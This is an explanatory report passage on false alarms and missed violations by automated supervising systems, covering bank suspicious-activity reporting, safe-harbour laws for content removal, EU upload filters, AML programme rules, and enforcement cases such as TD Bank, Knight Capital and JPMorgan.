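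A report alone may do the customer little harm, but losing an account can make it difficult to receive wages or pay rent. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, argues that banks close accounts after filing too many reports on a customer, because they risk large fines if the customer turns out to be a criminal. The ABA Banking Journal (2024), which represents the banks' side, says that the duty to file reports isn't itself the basis for closing accounts, and that banks investigate unusual activity under their own written policies. Both explanations could be true, since the same payments can prompt a report and, separately, a decision to close the account.

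Banks have an incentive to close accounts. If a bank earns $200 a year from an account, keeping it for another year loses money on average once the chance of a $200 million fine exceeds one in a million. The customer's loss isn't part of that calculation, and the law also protects banks that report too much.

Banks have often not told customers why they lost an account, but the secrecy rule is narrower than that silence might suggest. FinCEN and the other regulators clarified in September 2026 that a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions. It may also say that a closure may be related to suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal a report. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Regulators Clarify*, reads this as a signal that banks should be more forthcoming.

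The statement permits banks to explain themselves but doesn't require them to. A customer who doesn't know which transfer looked suspicious can't produce the invoice that would explain it. Reason magazine advises people in this position to contact the bank or complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. That may resolve a misunderstanding, but it is much weaker than a right to reasons and a fresh decision. In the formula, $q$ is probably low and $H$ high, so a bank that counted its customers' losses would need strong evidence before closing an account.

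### Whether good appeals justify a stricter supervisor

A platform might argue that a good appeals process justifies blocking more videos. It can restore a wrongly removed holiday video the next day but can't make viewers unsee a violent one, so it should remove both and let the person who posted the holiday video appeal. The argument is sound if the platform restores almost every harmless video quickly and the delay barely harms the person who posted it.

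Appeals are a poor remedy when most of the harm from a wrongful block happens immediately. A post announcing a demonstration tonight is useless tomorrow, and a blocked rent payment may have led to a late fee by the time the bank releases it. In such cases $hT$ is close to $H$ even when $T$ is short, so a successful appeal prevents very little of the harm.

The argument also fails if few people appeal. TikTok received about 6 complaints for every 100 actions it took on its own initiative. People it wrongly blocked presumably complain more often, but even if 20% of them appealed and every appeal succeeded, the average harm from a false alarm would fall by at most a fifth. Agarwal and colleagues note that groups who appeal less get less protection. A stricter supervisor would add false alarms in those groups too, and most of those errors would stay uncorrected.

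Fear of punishment may discourage some honest users from appealing. The Digital Services Act lets platforms act against people who repeatedly file baseless complaints. Maynard found that in half a year YouTube reported 1.5 million suspensions on this ground and decided 7.0 million complaints. Many of the suspended users may have been abusing the system, but the figures leave out anyone who decided not to risk an appeal.

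A fast appeal doesn't help if the reviewer repeats the supervisor's mistake. Suppose 100 people each have a post wrongly blocked, and half of them appeal. A reviewer who recognises 80% of the mistakes restores 40 posts, while one who shares the supervisor's misreading of the rules and recognises only 20% restores ten. A platform with the second reviewer reports fewer reversals, so it looks more accurate. If its auditors share the misreading too, its measured precision will be too high.

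Evidence from the user can help an appeal avoid repeating the original mistake. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) studied language models that judge appeals in e-commerce. Of 27 test cases, the 19 that ended in a reversal had required more investigation than the rest. The sample is small, but it suggests that a quick second look at the same evidence tends to confirm the original mistake.

A stricter threshold also leads to more complaints, which can make appeals slower or less careful. The platform should therefore use the values of $q$ and $T$ it expects after the change, because the current values would understate the harm from the stricter threshold.

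An operator can also correct false alarms without waiting for everyone affected to complain. If several successful appeals trace to the same faulty rule, the operator can restore everything the rule removed. According to Agarwal and colleagues, platforms already make some bulk restorations after withdrawing a faulty classifier, including for people who never appealed.

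## Legal protection for false alarms

Someone who loses money or an account through a false alarm might sue the company whose supervising system raised it. In the United States, four laws block many of these claims. They protect banks that report suspicious transactions, online services that remove objectionable material, hosts that take down material over copyright complaints, and platforms that remove intimate images published without consent.

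| Law | Protected act | Condition | Left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3) | Reporting a possible violation to a government agency without telling the customer | None in most courts, a good-faith suspicion in one circuit | Action by the government, and other acts such as closing the account |
| Section 230(c)(2)(A) | Restricting material that the provider considers objectionable | Voluntary action in good faith | Bad-faith removals, federal crimes, intellectual property claims |
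| Section 512(g) | Removing material over alleged or apparent copyright infringement | Good faith and, after a formal notice, a chance for the user to object | Hosts that ignore a valid objection |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Removing an alleged intimate image published without consent | Good faith, and facts that make the unlawful publication apparent | Bad-faith removals |

None of the four sets a maximum false-alarm rate. A company can lose its protection because of its motives or because it skipped a required step, but generally not because its software is often wrong.

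### Whether a bank must report in good faith

Banks have the broadest protection. The safe harbour in the U.S. Code's *Compliance, Exemptions, and Summons Authority* protects a bank from liability to anyone for reporting "any possible violation of law or regulation" to a government agency, or for keeping the report from the customer. A contract can't override this protection, but the government can still fine or prosecute the bank.

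A report can have serious consequences, as the First Circuit's *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003) shows. Palmer Stoutt, a businessman, deposited a $300,000 cheque that his other account couldn't cover, and used the money for an investment that turned out to be a scam. His bank reported suspected cheque fraud to the FBI. An investigation led to his arrest and indictment, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Stoutt sued the bank for defamation and malicious prosecution, among other things, and lost because of the safe harbour. (The court also saw little evidence that the bank had been careless, since Stoutt admitted knowing that the funds weren't there.)

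Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a bank must have acted in good faith to be protected. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida* (1997), a customer alleged that her bank had twice shown federal agents the contents of her wire transfers on only their "verbal instructions". The court held that a bank is protected if it has a "good faith suspicion" of a violation, even if there was none. Nothing in the complaint suggested that the bank had suspected anything, so the claim could go ahead, but the bank's later disclosure under a seizure warrant was protected. In a companion case, a bank had noticed unusual movements in some accounts, and agents then saw the details of transfers involving nearly 1,100 accounts. According to a letter from the FDIC (1998), a US bank regulator, the court refused protection because the bank hadn't shown a good-faith link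 between its suspicion and all those accounts.

The Second Circuit rejected any good-faith condition in *Lee v. Bankers Trust Company* (1999) because the statute doesn't mention one and Congress had dropped one from an earlier draft. The court added that, under such a condition, a bank would have to prove it wrote a report in good faith while the law forbade it to reveal the report or even admit that it existed. The First Circuit agreed in Stoutt's case. FinCEN publicised a 2004 Texas ruling that also upheld the broad protection. National Law Review's *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision?* (2018) explains that even a malicious false report is immune from civil suits in most of the country.

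The split has limited effect on ordinary software errors, since both readings protect an honest mistake. But under the Eleventh Circuit's condition, a bank that let software file reports without human review might have to show that someone had reason to trust the software's score. The protection is also narrower when banks warn each other instead of the government. A separate safe harbour covers that sharing, and FinCEN interprets it as including suspected fraud, but no court has tested this, according to a former regulator cited in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*.

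### Good faith in content removal

Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects an online service that removes material it considers violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the US Constitution protects that material. A related clause covers companies that supply filtering tools. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a security program had flagged a competitor's software as potentially unwanted. The Ninth Circuit held that the law doesn't protect blocking intended to hurt a competitor.

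Good faith here concerns the provider's motive. If a classifier wrongly removes thousands of posts, the provider keeps its protection as long as it honestly meant to remove objectionable ones. Often the provider doesn't need to show good faith at all, because courts have also applied section 230(c)(1), which has no good-faith condition, to removals. The Ninth Circuit did so in *Fyk v. Facebook* (2020), even though the user alleged that Facebook had removed his pages for financial gain.

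Copyright law attaches more conditions. Under section 512(g) of the Copyright Act, a host that removes material in good faith isn't liable to the user, even if the material turns out to be lawful. If the host acted on a formal notice from a copyright holder, it must tell the user promptly, accept a counter-notice, and restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving one, unless the copyright holder goes to court. A host that removes material on its own initiative, for example because its filter found a match, has the same protection without following this procedure, so its users have fewer rights than they would if a copyright holder had complained.

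Under Section 512(f), anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing must pay for the resulting damage. *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* (2016) shows how hard it is to prove that a misrepresentation was knowing. Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and YouTube removed it after a notice from Universal. The Ninth Circuit held that a copyright holder must consider fair use, meaning lawful use without permission, before sending a notice. But an honest belief that the use is unlawful is enough, even if it is unreasonable. An earlier version of the opinion suggested that algorithms might be an acceptable way to consider fair use. The court deleted that passage in 2016, so it remains unclear when an automated notice meets the test.

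The TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) has fewer safeguards than the copyright rules, with no counter-notice procedure and no specific penalty for a knowingly false request. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Act protects good-faith removals even if the image proves lawful. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from platforms that don't reasonably comply. If wrongly removing an image costs a platform $5 in lost goodwill and wrongly keeping one costs $50,000, its cheapest policy is to remove any image with more than a 0.01% chance of being covered by the Act.

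A low threshold may still be right for these images, because they spread quickly and the harm to the victim is severe, while the loss of a lawful video is often minor. But someone could abuse the procedure to remove a video that isn't intimate, such as an embarrassing news clip. A platform that removed everything on request might then lose the Act's protection, which requires facts that make the unlawful publication apparent. Section 230 would probably still protect it.

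### Why protected supervisors report too much

A bank that reports an innocent customer pays only for its staff's time, but it risks a large fine if it fails to report a criminal. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts that year's civil penalties at more than $1.3 billion. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how this imbalance affects the value of the reports.

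In his model, a bank monitors transfers and receives either a high or a low signal of money laundering for each one. Investigators learn only whether the bank reported the transfer, not how suspicious it looked. If they uncover laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine $F$. Let $I$ be the probability that they would uncover laundering in an unreported transfer, and $c$ the cost of filing a report. The bank reports a transfer if its probability $p$ of being laundering satisfies

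$$p > \frac{c}{I F}.$$

This formula doesn't include the customer's loss, so a higher fine lowers the threshold, and only the cost of filing limits how far it falls.

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 transfers are laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time for both laundering and legitimate transfers. Then 10,800 transfers have high signals, and 900 of them (8.3%) are laundering. Of the 89,200 transfers with low signals, only 100 (0.11%) are. If a report costs $100 and investigators would uncover 5% of unreported laundering, the bank reports nothing when the fine is below $24,000. It reports only the transfers with high signals when the fine is between $24,000 and about $1.8 million, and every transfer when the fine is higher.

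Investigators with time to examine 1,000 transfers will find about 83 cases of laundering if the bank reports only high-signal transfers, but about ten if it reports everything, the same as if it had reported nothing. In the full model, investigators also choose how hard to look, and the bank pays for monitoring. As the fine increases, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to where they started, which Takáts calls "crying wolf." Society is then worse off than with no fines, because it has paid for the monitoring and the reports.

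The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators will look harder for more harmful crimes, which raises $I$, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive. Takáts therefore suggests that the United States may have been wrong to raise fines after the September 2001 attacks.

Cheaper reporting also makes the problem worse. If AI cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, a fine of about $180,000, rather than $1.8 million, would be enough to make the bank in the example report everything. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to increase filings dramatically without necessarily making them more useful.

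Takáts proposes lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period without fines for banks that report well. In the example, a $900 fee would let fines go higher, to about $18 million, before the bank reports everything. It would also raise the minimum fine needed to get any reports, from $24,000 to $240,000. Charging a fee doesn't require anyone to prove a particular report wrong, so it avoids the secrecy problem in *Lee*.

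### Evidence on reports and their use

Takáts found a pattern in US data that fits his model. FinCEN's fines for neglecting suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same.

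This evidence is fairly weak because it covers only a few years, and prosecutors might have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as a change in priorities. Prosecutions also began to fall before FinCEN imposed its first fines in 2002, though a broader measure of fines and restitution had already risen sixfold between 1996 and 2001.

Institutions filed fewer than 700,000 suspicious activity reports in 2004, according to Takáts's chart. FinCEN counts 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 and 4.8 million in 2025. According to PYMNTS, Treasury officials have acknowledged that expecting institutions to report every borderline case had "flooded the system with noise".

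Investigators seem to act on only a small share of these reports. The Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate applied to all the reports, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. These figures undercount how often reports are used, because investigators can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

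Anthony (2026) makes a harsher comparison in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, between 28.7 million bank secrecy filings and the roughly 275 criminal investigations he estimates they started at the tax agency, the IRS, in 2025. But 21.5 million of those filings are currency transaction reports, which are routine filings on large cash transactions, and the 275 seems to count only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report. There were 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 17,500 for each investigation. That is still a very low rate of investigation, though it covers only one agency.

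Reports can help without starting an investigation. The IRS (2026) found a suspicious activity report on the main subject in nearly 80% of its criminal investigations, while 11.7% began with a bank secrecy filing of any kind. However, investigators might have solved those cases without the reports. FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes list about 20,000 suspicious activity reports on subjects of investigation in 2025, or 0.4% of that year's total. In a FinCEN survey, 90% of users said the data helped them identify new leads, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

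Critics also cite a finding by the congressional watchdog GAO that agencies accessed only about 5.4% of currency transaction reports from 2014 to 2023 (Reg Report, *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports*, 2024). This is little evidence that banks raise too many false alarms, because they don't use their judgment in filing these reports.

Evidence from Italy suggests that more reports aren't always worse, contrary to a simple version of the theory. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reporting before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality ones. This is compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting.

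His assumption that investigators learn only whether a report exists also looks less realistic now. Authorised users and agencies searched FinCEN's data more than 63.9 million times in 2025. An investigator who searches for a suspect's name doesn't have to read the other 4.8 million reports, so one more weak report about somebody else does little harm. Dilution is a bigger problem for teams that read incoming reports to find new suspects. The figures show that most reports lead to no visible action, but they don't measure how much the extra reports have reduced the value of the rest.

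### The case for protecting false alarms

Without legal protection, banks would have a strong reason not to report doubtful cases. In Takáts's example, even a transfer with a high signal is 92% likely to be legal. A bank that had to compensate every innocent customer would lose money on most of its reports, while the public would get most of the benefit from the correct ones. The Eleventh Circuit requires good faith for immunity, but it recognised that the immunity encourages banks to help fight crime.

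Broad immunity is easier to justify for reports than for removals. As the First Circuit pointed out, the authorities decide which reports to investigate, so they can stop many false alarms before the customer suffers. They didn't stop the one about Stoutt, however, until after his indictment. When a platform removes a post, no one else checks the decision before it affects the user.

This defence supports protecting honest mistakes, but it is much weaker for malicious reports. The First Circuit found the policy arguments about evenly balanced. It accepted that a good-faith condition might not greatly discourage reporting and that, without the condition, some people would have no civil remedy. But proving what a bank believed often takes a trial, and the prospect of a trial could deter honest reports too. The court also noted that the government can prosecute wilfully false reports.

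Congress could reduce excessive reporting without exposing banks to more lawsuits. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) urged FinCEN to focus reporting on high-risk behaviour instead of expecting reports on types of transactions that rarely lead to law enforcement action. This would ease the pressure to report, and banks that reported honest suspicions would keep their immunity.

### A legal limit on false alarms

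European copyright law takes the opposite approach and limits false alarms directly. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless they make "best efforts" to prevent them. Poland asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the parts that it believed would force platforms to filter uploads. In case C-401/19 (2022), the court agreed that platforms with many uploads would have to use automatic filters and that this restricted freedom of expression, but it upheld the article because of its safeguards.

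The most important safeguard is that a filter must distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. A filter that might fail to do so, and so block lawful posts, would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The court noted that Article 17 requires platforms to make their best efforts against infringing uploads, but requires a specific result for lawful ones, which must not become unavailable because of platforms' cooperation with copyright holders. Users also have a right to complain, but the court didn't treat complaints as a substitute for an adequate filter. The law also can't require platforms to block material if they would have to assess for themselves whether it is unlawful.

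The court gave no number for "adequately", and the choice of measure could decide a case. The supervisor in the first section's table could seem adequate because it lets through 99% of acceptable actions, or inadequate because more than 99% of its alarms are false. The court's adviser, Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, had proposed a stricter test. He argued that the false-positive rate should be as low as possible, and that platforms shouldn't use filters for types of work where current technology would produce a significant rate.

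Germany's 2021 law turned the principle into rules that software can apply. It presumes that certain short extracts are lawful if they make up less than half of the original work and the user combines them with other material. For non-commercial uses, the limits include 15 seconds of film or sound and 160 characters of text. Platforms must generally leave such uploads online until they have decided any complaint from the copyright holder. Lenz's video contained about 20 seconds of the song, so it would have exceeded the 15-second limit, although she could have marked the use as legally permitted.

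These limits reduce false alarms but let more infringement through, which harms copyright holders. A fifteen-second clip can show a goal from a football match, which may be the part most people wanted to watch.

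## Legal excuses for missed violations

Few laws specify what share of violations an operator's supervising system may miss. Regulators and courts usually ask whether the operator designed the system reasonably, ran it on everything it was supposed to cover, and fixed known faults. They can check this from design documents, data feeds and test records. To enforce a maximum miss rate, they would need to know how many violations went undetected.

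An operator can therefore miss many violations without breaking the law. US sanctions law is stricter, since it can penalise a careful company for a single miss. US law on online hosting is more lenient and protects even careless platforms from most claims.

### Designing and running a bank's monitoring

US banks must have an anti-money-laundering programme, which usually includes software that monitors transactions. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that would change how regulators judge these programmes. FinCEN accepts that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. It separates the duty to establish a programme from the duty to maintain it. A bank establishes a programme by designing controls that fit its risks, arranging independent tests, appointing a US-based compliance officer and training its staff. It maintains the programme by carrying out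 that design "in all material respects".

Once a bank has properly established its programme, FinCEN would take enforcement or major supervisory action over poor implementation only if the failure was "significant or systemic". Isolated, technical or immaterial lapses wouldn't qualify. A defective design gets no such protection, and a good design can become defective if the bank's risks change and the bank doesn't update it.

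Suppose a bank's software monitors every wire transfer, and an investigator wrongly closes one alert about a money launderer. That miss alone wouldn't justify action under the proposal. If the bank then launches instant payments without assessing their risks or adapting its controls, its programme may no longer count as established, and regulators could act without showing a systemic failure. If the bank instead monitors the new payments but leaves thousands of alerts unread for months, regulators would have to show that the failure was significant or systemic, which shouldn't be difficult.

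FinCEN's examples of failures that could justify action include consistently ignoring warnings because resources have become inadequate, as U.S. Bank did when it capped its alerts, and using a monitoring system that misses "material volumes or types of transactions". A bank might learn of such problems from independent tests, examiners' informal comments, backlog reports or its own staff. It risks a penalty if it doesn't reasonably address them.

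The protection also covers only banks, not the ten other kinds of institution in the proposal, such as casinos and securities brokers. It applies only to actions based on the programme rule, so FinCEN could presumably still penalise a bank for failing to file a particular report. It doesn't affect criminal liability. Penalties that it doesn't cover remain large. In August 2026, FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). UBS had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier case.

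### Objections to "significant or systemic"

The proposal responds to complaints about a version that FinCEN published in 2024 and has now abandoned. In the 86 comments on that version, several commenters asked FinCEN to make clear that an effective programme doesn't have to be perfect. Others called the version too prescriptive and feared that examiners would penalise banks for moving staff from low-risk customers to high-risk ones. FinCEN now proposes that examiners not substitute their own judgment for a bank's reasonable decisions about resources, though they would still check whether those decisions follow from a sound assessment of the bank's risks.

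In July 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule for the 858 institutions it supervises (Orrick, *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks*, 2026). Barr, one of its governors, voted against the proposal. His *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs* (2026) objects to "a new, undefined standard" that might make it harder to show whether a bank complies. Both agencies seem to see the difficulty, since both asked the public whether the phrase needs clarifying.

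The standard is not as new as Barr suggests. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's director said in 2014 that the agency would bring civil actions over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". The law firm Davis Polk doubts that the proposal would materially reduce banks' compliance burden. But a binding rule would be harder for a future director to abandon than a policy set out in a speech.

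Barr is right that the phrase is vague, but a numerical limit on misses wouldn't fix it, because neither the bank nor the examiner knows the true miss rate. The agencies could more easily define failures of coverage, because banks can directly measure the share of their transaction value that goes unmonitored. For example, the agencies could presume a failure to be significant if a bank left more than a stated share unmonitored without a written reason.

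The two proposals also differ in procedure. Under FinCEN's version, the other federal bank regulators would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a significant supervisory action and consider its views. The Federal Reserve left this step out, as WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) explains, so two banks with the same monitoring gap could go through different processes.

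Morrison Foerster still described both rules as proposals on 26 October 2026, and neither agency appears to have issued a final rule by early December. Under both proposals, a final rule would take effect 12 months after it is issued, so the new standard is unlikely to apply before the end of 2027.

### AI tools and the guidance on testing models

FinCEN encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI but doesn't require any particular technology. It says a bank that experiments responsibly won't face a greater risk of enforcement "solely" because it used an innovative tool. Its director would also count effective use of AI in a bank's favour when deciding whether to act. The Federal Reserve encourages the same technologies in its proposal.

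These statements protect a bank's choice of tool, but they don't excuse violations the tool misses. If a bank replaced its monitoring rules with a language model and forgot to connect one type of payment, it would have the same gap in coverage as before. It could mention its use of AI when FinCEN considered a penalty, but the factor gives credit for "demonstrable outputs", and a system that received no data on those payments would have produced none for them.

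A bank also needs a way to show that its software works. Until April 2026, US regulators' main guidance on this was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, then replaced that letter and a 2021 statement about models for anti-money-laundering work. Two other bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, issued the same guidance.

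SR 26-2 describes three parts of validation. A bank examines whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compares its outputs with real outcomes, and keeps monitoring its performance as products and customers change. For transaction monitoring, the comparison with outcomes has to include a sample of unflagged transactions, or it will leave out the violations the system missed.

The guidance is voluntary. A bank won't face supervisory criticism just for not following it, but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

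The guidance excludes two common kinds of supervisor. One is generative and agentic AI, because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving", and the other is fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The consultancy Stout notes that basic alert thresholds may therefore no longer count as models. The guidance would cover a classifier trained on past fraud, but probably not a rule that flags every transfer above $10,000 or a language model that reads alerts and closes the harmless ones.

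American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that this leaves bankers to sort out the problems of agentic AI on their own. SR 26-2 tells them to choose suitable controls for any tool it doesn't cover, but that gives a bank little to cite in its defense if its AI agent wrongly closes a thousand alerts. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

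The exclusion of fixed rules may matter more for now. U.S. Bank's worst failure came from limits on the number of alerts, which are simple arithmetic. A bank that tests its statistical models thoroughly but doesn't examine such limits could follow SR 26-2 closely and still miss most of the violations it should report.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank's US business left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the US Justice Department. The unmonitored transactions included most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, which handles payments such as wages and bills. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the law on anti-money-laundering programmes.

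This was a failure of coverage, so even very accurate software couldn't have made up for it. If money laundering was spread across transactions in proportion to their value, a monitor with 90% recall on the transactions it examined would have caught

$$8\% \times 90\% \approx 7\%$$

of the total. Perfect recall would have raised that only to 8%. Extending the same monitor to half of the bank's transactions would have raised it to 45%.

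The Justice Department also found that the bank had known about weaknesses in its programme for years. Senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", which meant the programme's budget wasn't supposed to grow each year, even though the bank's risks did. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

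That $670 million is less than 0.004% of the unmonitored total, and not all of it depended on the gap in monitoring. One network moved more than $470 million, mostly through large cash deposits, and bribed employees with gift cards. The bank's knowing failure to monitor was itself an offence, so prosecutors didn't have to show that laundering was common in the unmonitored payments or that better software would have stopped every network. The bank agreed to pay about $3 billion to several authorities, including $1.3 billion to FinCEN.

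The proposed FinCEN rule wouldn't have excused this. FinCEN's own examples of failures it wouldn't excuse include a monitoring system that misses whole types of transactions. If the system's design leaves them out without a good reason, the programme may not count as established.

### Strict liability for sanctions

US sanctions law has no comparable excuse. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a list of people and companies that Americans may not do business with. OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that deals with anyone on the list, even if the company didn't know and had no reason to know. This is strict liability, and a well-designed screening program is no defence.

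The quality of the program still affects the penalty. In 2019, Apple agreed to pay $466,912 because its App Store had distributed apps from SIS, a Slovenian company on the sanctions list. According to OFAC, Apple's software failed to match "SIS DOO" in its records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. Apple also screened only the people it recorded as developers, not everyone named on an account, so it missed the company's owner, who was on the list too.

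The maximum legal penalty was about $74.3 million. OFAC judged that the case wasn't egregious and gave Apple credit for voluntarily reporting the violations, so its guidelines set the starting point at half the value of the transactions. Customers had paid $1,152,868 for the apps, which made the starting point $576,434. OFAC then reduced that by 19%, and Apple paid about 0.6% of the maximum.

OFAC therefore considers an operator's care when it sets the penalty amount, after it has established the violation. For minor misses, the difference from a reasonableness standard can be small, since OFAC closes many cases with a warning letter or no action. The difference is greater for a company that handles large payments, because it can't know beforehand that OFAC will be lenient. The company has a strong reason to flag every name that faintly resembles one on the list, which causes false alarms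 for customers who share a common name with a listed person.

Apple's miss was also easy to prevent. A test file containing a few known names in different formats would have exposed it in minutes. Apple might have been liable even under a reasonableness standard, so the case is a better example of how OFAC sets penalties than of a blameless company penalized under strict liability.

### Knight Capital and checks before a trade

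Trading rules apply the reasonableness standard most directly to machines that supervise machines. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to a market to maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

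Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, was the first firm penalised under the rule. On 1 August 2012, its order router began sending orders by mistake. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and the new instructions reactivated an old function on that server. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but engineers had earlier moved the code that counted the shares, so it kept going. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market, which led to more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost Knight over $460 million.

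The SEC's 2013 order doesn't fault Knight simply because a program malfunctioned. It identifies controls that were missing:

- Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to any control that could stop trading.
- Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the installation of new code.

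By the time Knight stopped the router, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. Together these positions were more than 3,000 times the account's limit. An automatic block at even a hundred times the limit would have stopped the router after a small fraction of the damage, so the threshold didn't need careful tuning, as with Citigroup's mistaken basket of shares.

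Knight had also received warnings. Before the market opened, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Earlier, in October 2011, Knight had lost almost $7.5 million when a desk kept using test data after trading resumed. The SEC criticised the firm for fixing the specific cause of that loss without asking what else could go wrong.

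The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost. Knight's own losses were a much stronger incentive to install such controls than the fine. Firms have less incentive to catch market manipulation by a client, because a miss mostly harms other traders.

### Surveillance after a trade

The EU's surveillance rule for algorithmic trading, described in the first section, is Article 13 of a regulation known as RTS 6. It covers a firm's own orders and clients' orders that pass through its systems.

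The rule is unusual in making firms review both false alarms and misses. A firm can't justify a large number of useless alerts by showing that it missed nothing, or justify having few alerts by showing that they were accurate. But because the rule lets each firm decide how to balance the two, a regulator will find it harder to challenge that balance than to check whether the system covers every order, whether the firm carried out its review and whether anyone acted on the results.

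Regulators have penalised firms for inadequate surveillance without needing to estimate the share of violations it missed. In 2022, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup's London investment firm £12.6 million over its surveillance for market abuse. After new European rules took effect in 2016, the firm had taken 18 months to identify and assess the risks that its surveillance needed to cover.

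Regulators penalized JPMorgan in 2024 for an even simpler fault. The OCC found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. According to the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, most of the unmonitored orders on one exchange came from three large algorithmic trading firms that used JPMorgan's market access. The bank had assumed that data sent directly by an exchange was complete, so it hadn't checked that all the orders reached its surveillance software.

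The OCC fined JPMorgan $250 million, and the Federal Reserve fined it about $98 million. The CFTC imposed a $200 million fine but credited $100 million of the other penalties toward it, bringing the total to about $450 million. JPMorgan had found the gap itself, and told investors that its review hadn't identified any employee misconduct or harm to clients or the market.

If that is correct, JPMorgan paid this sum without a single proven miss. The penalty is defensible, though it may seem harsh, because a surveillance duty that applied only after someone proved manipulation would give firms a reason not to look for it. Counting orders would also have revealed the problem. If an exchange's records show a billion orders from a firm and the surveillance system received ten million, the firm knows that 99% are missing without judging whether any were manipulative.

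### Online hosts in the United States

Online hosts have much broader protection for missed violations than banks or trading firms do. Under Section 230(c)(1) of the US Communications Decency Act, a provider shall not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a post can sue its author but generally not the platform that failed to remove it.

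Congress passed the provision partly because hosts had been punished for supervising. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it used software to screen them for offensive words. An earlier ruling had protected CompuServe, which didn't review posts before they appeared. A host that screened posts imperfectly was in a worse legal position than one that didn't screen them at all.

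Section 230 removed this disadvantage, and courts went further. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit protected a host that had allegedly been slow to remove defamatory posts after the victim complained. The protection therefore doesn't depend on reasonable design, testing or even a prompt response to a known violation. It doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims, certain claims about sex trafficking or content the host helped create.

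Recommendation algorithms have made the last exception harder to apply. A platform's classifier may miss a dangerous video, and its recommendation system may then show it to millions of people. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that section 230 didn't protect TikTok's recommendation of a choking challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died after trying it. The court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. The Fourth Circuit took a different view of Facebook's algorithm in 2025, so the same miss may have different legal consequences in different parts of the country.

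### Online hosts in the European Union

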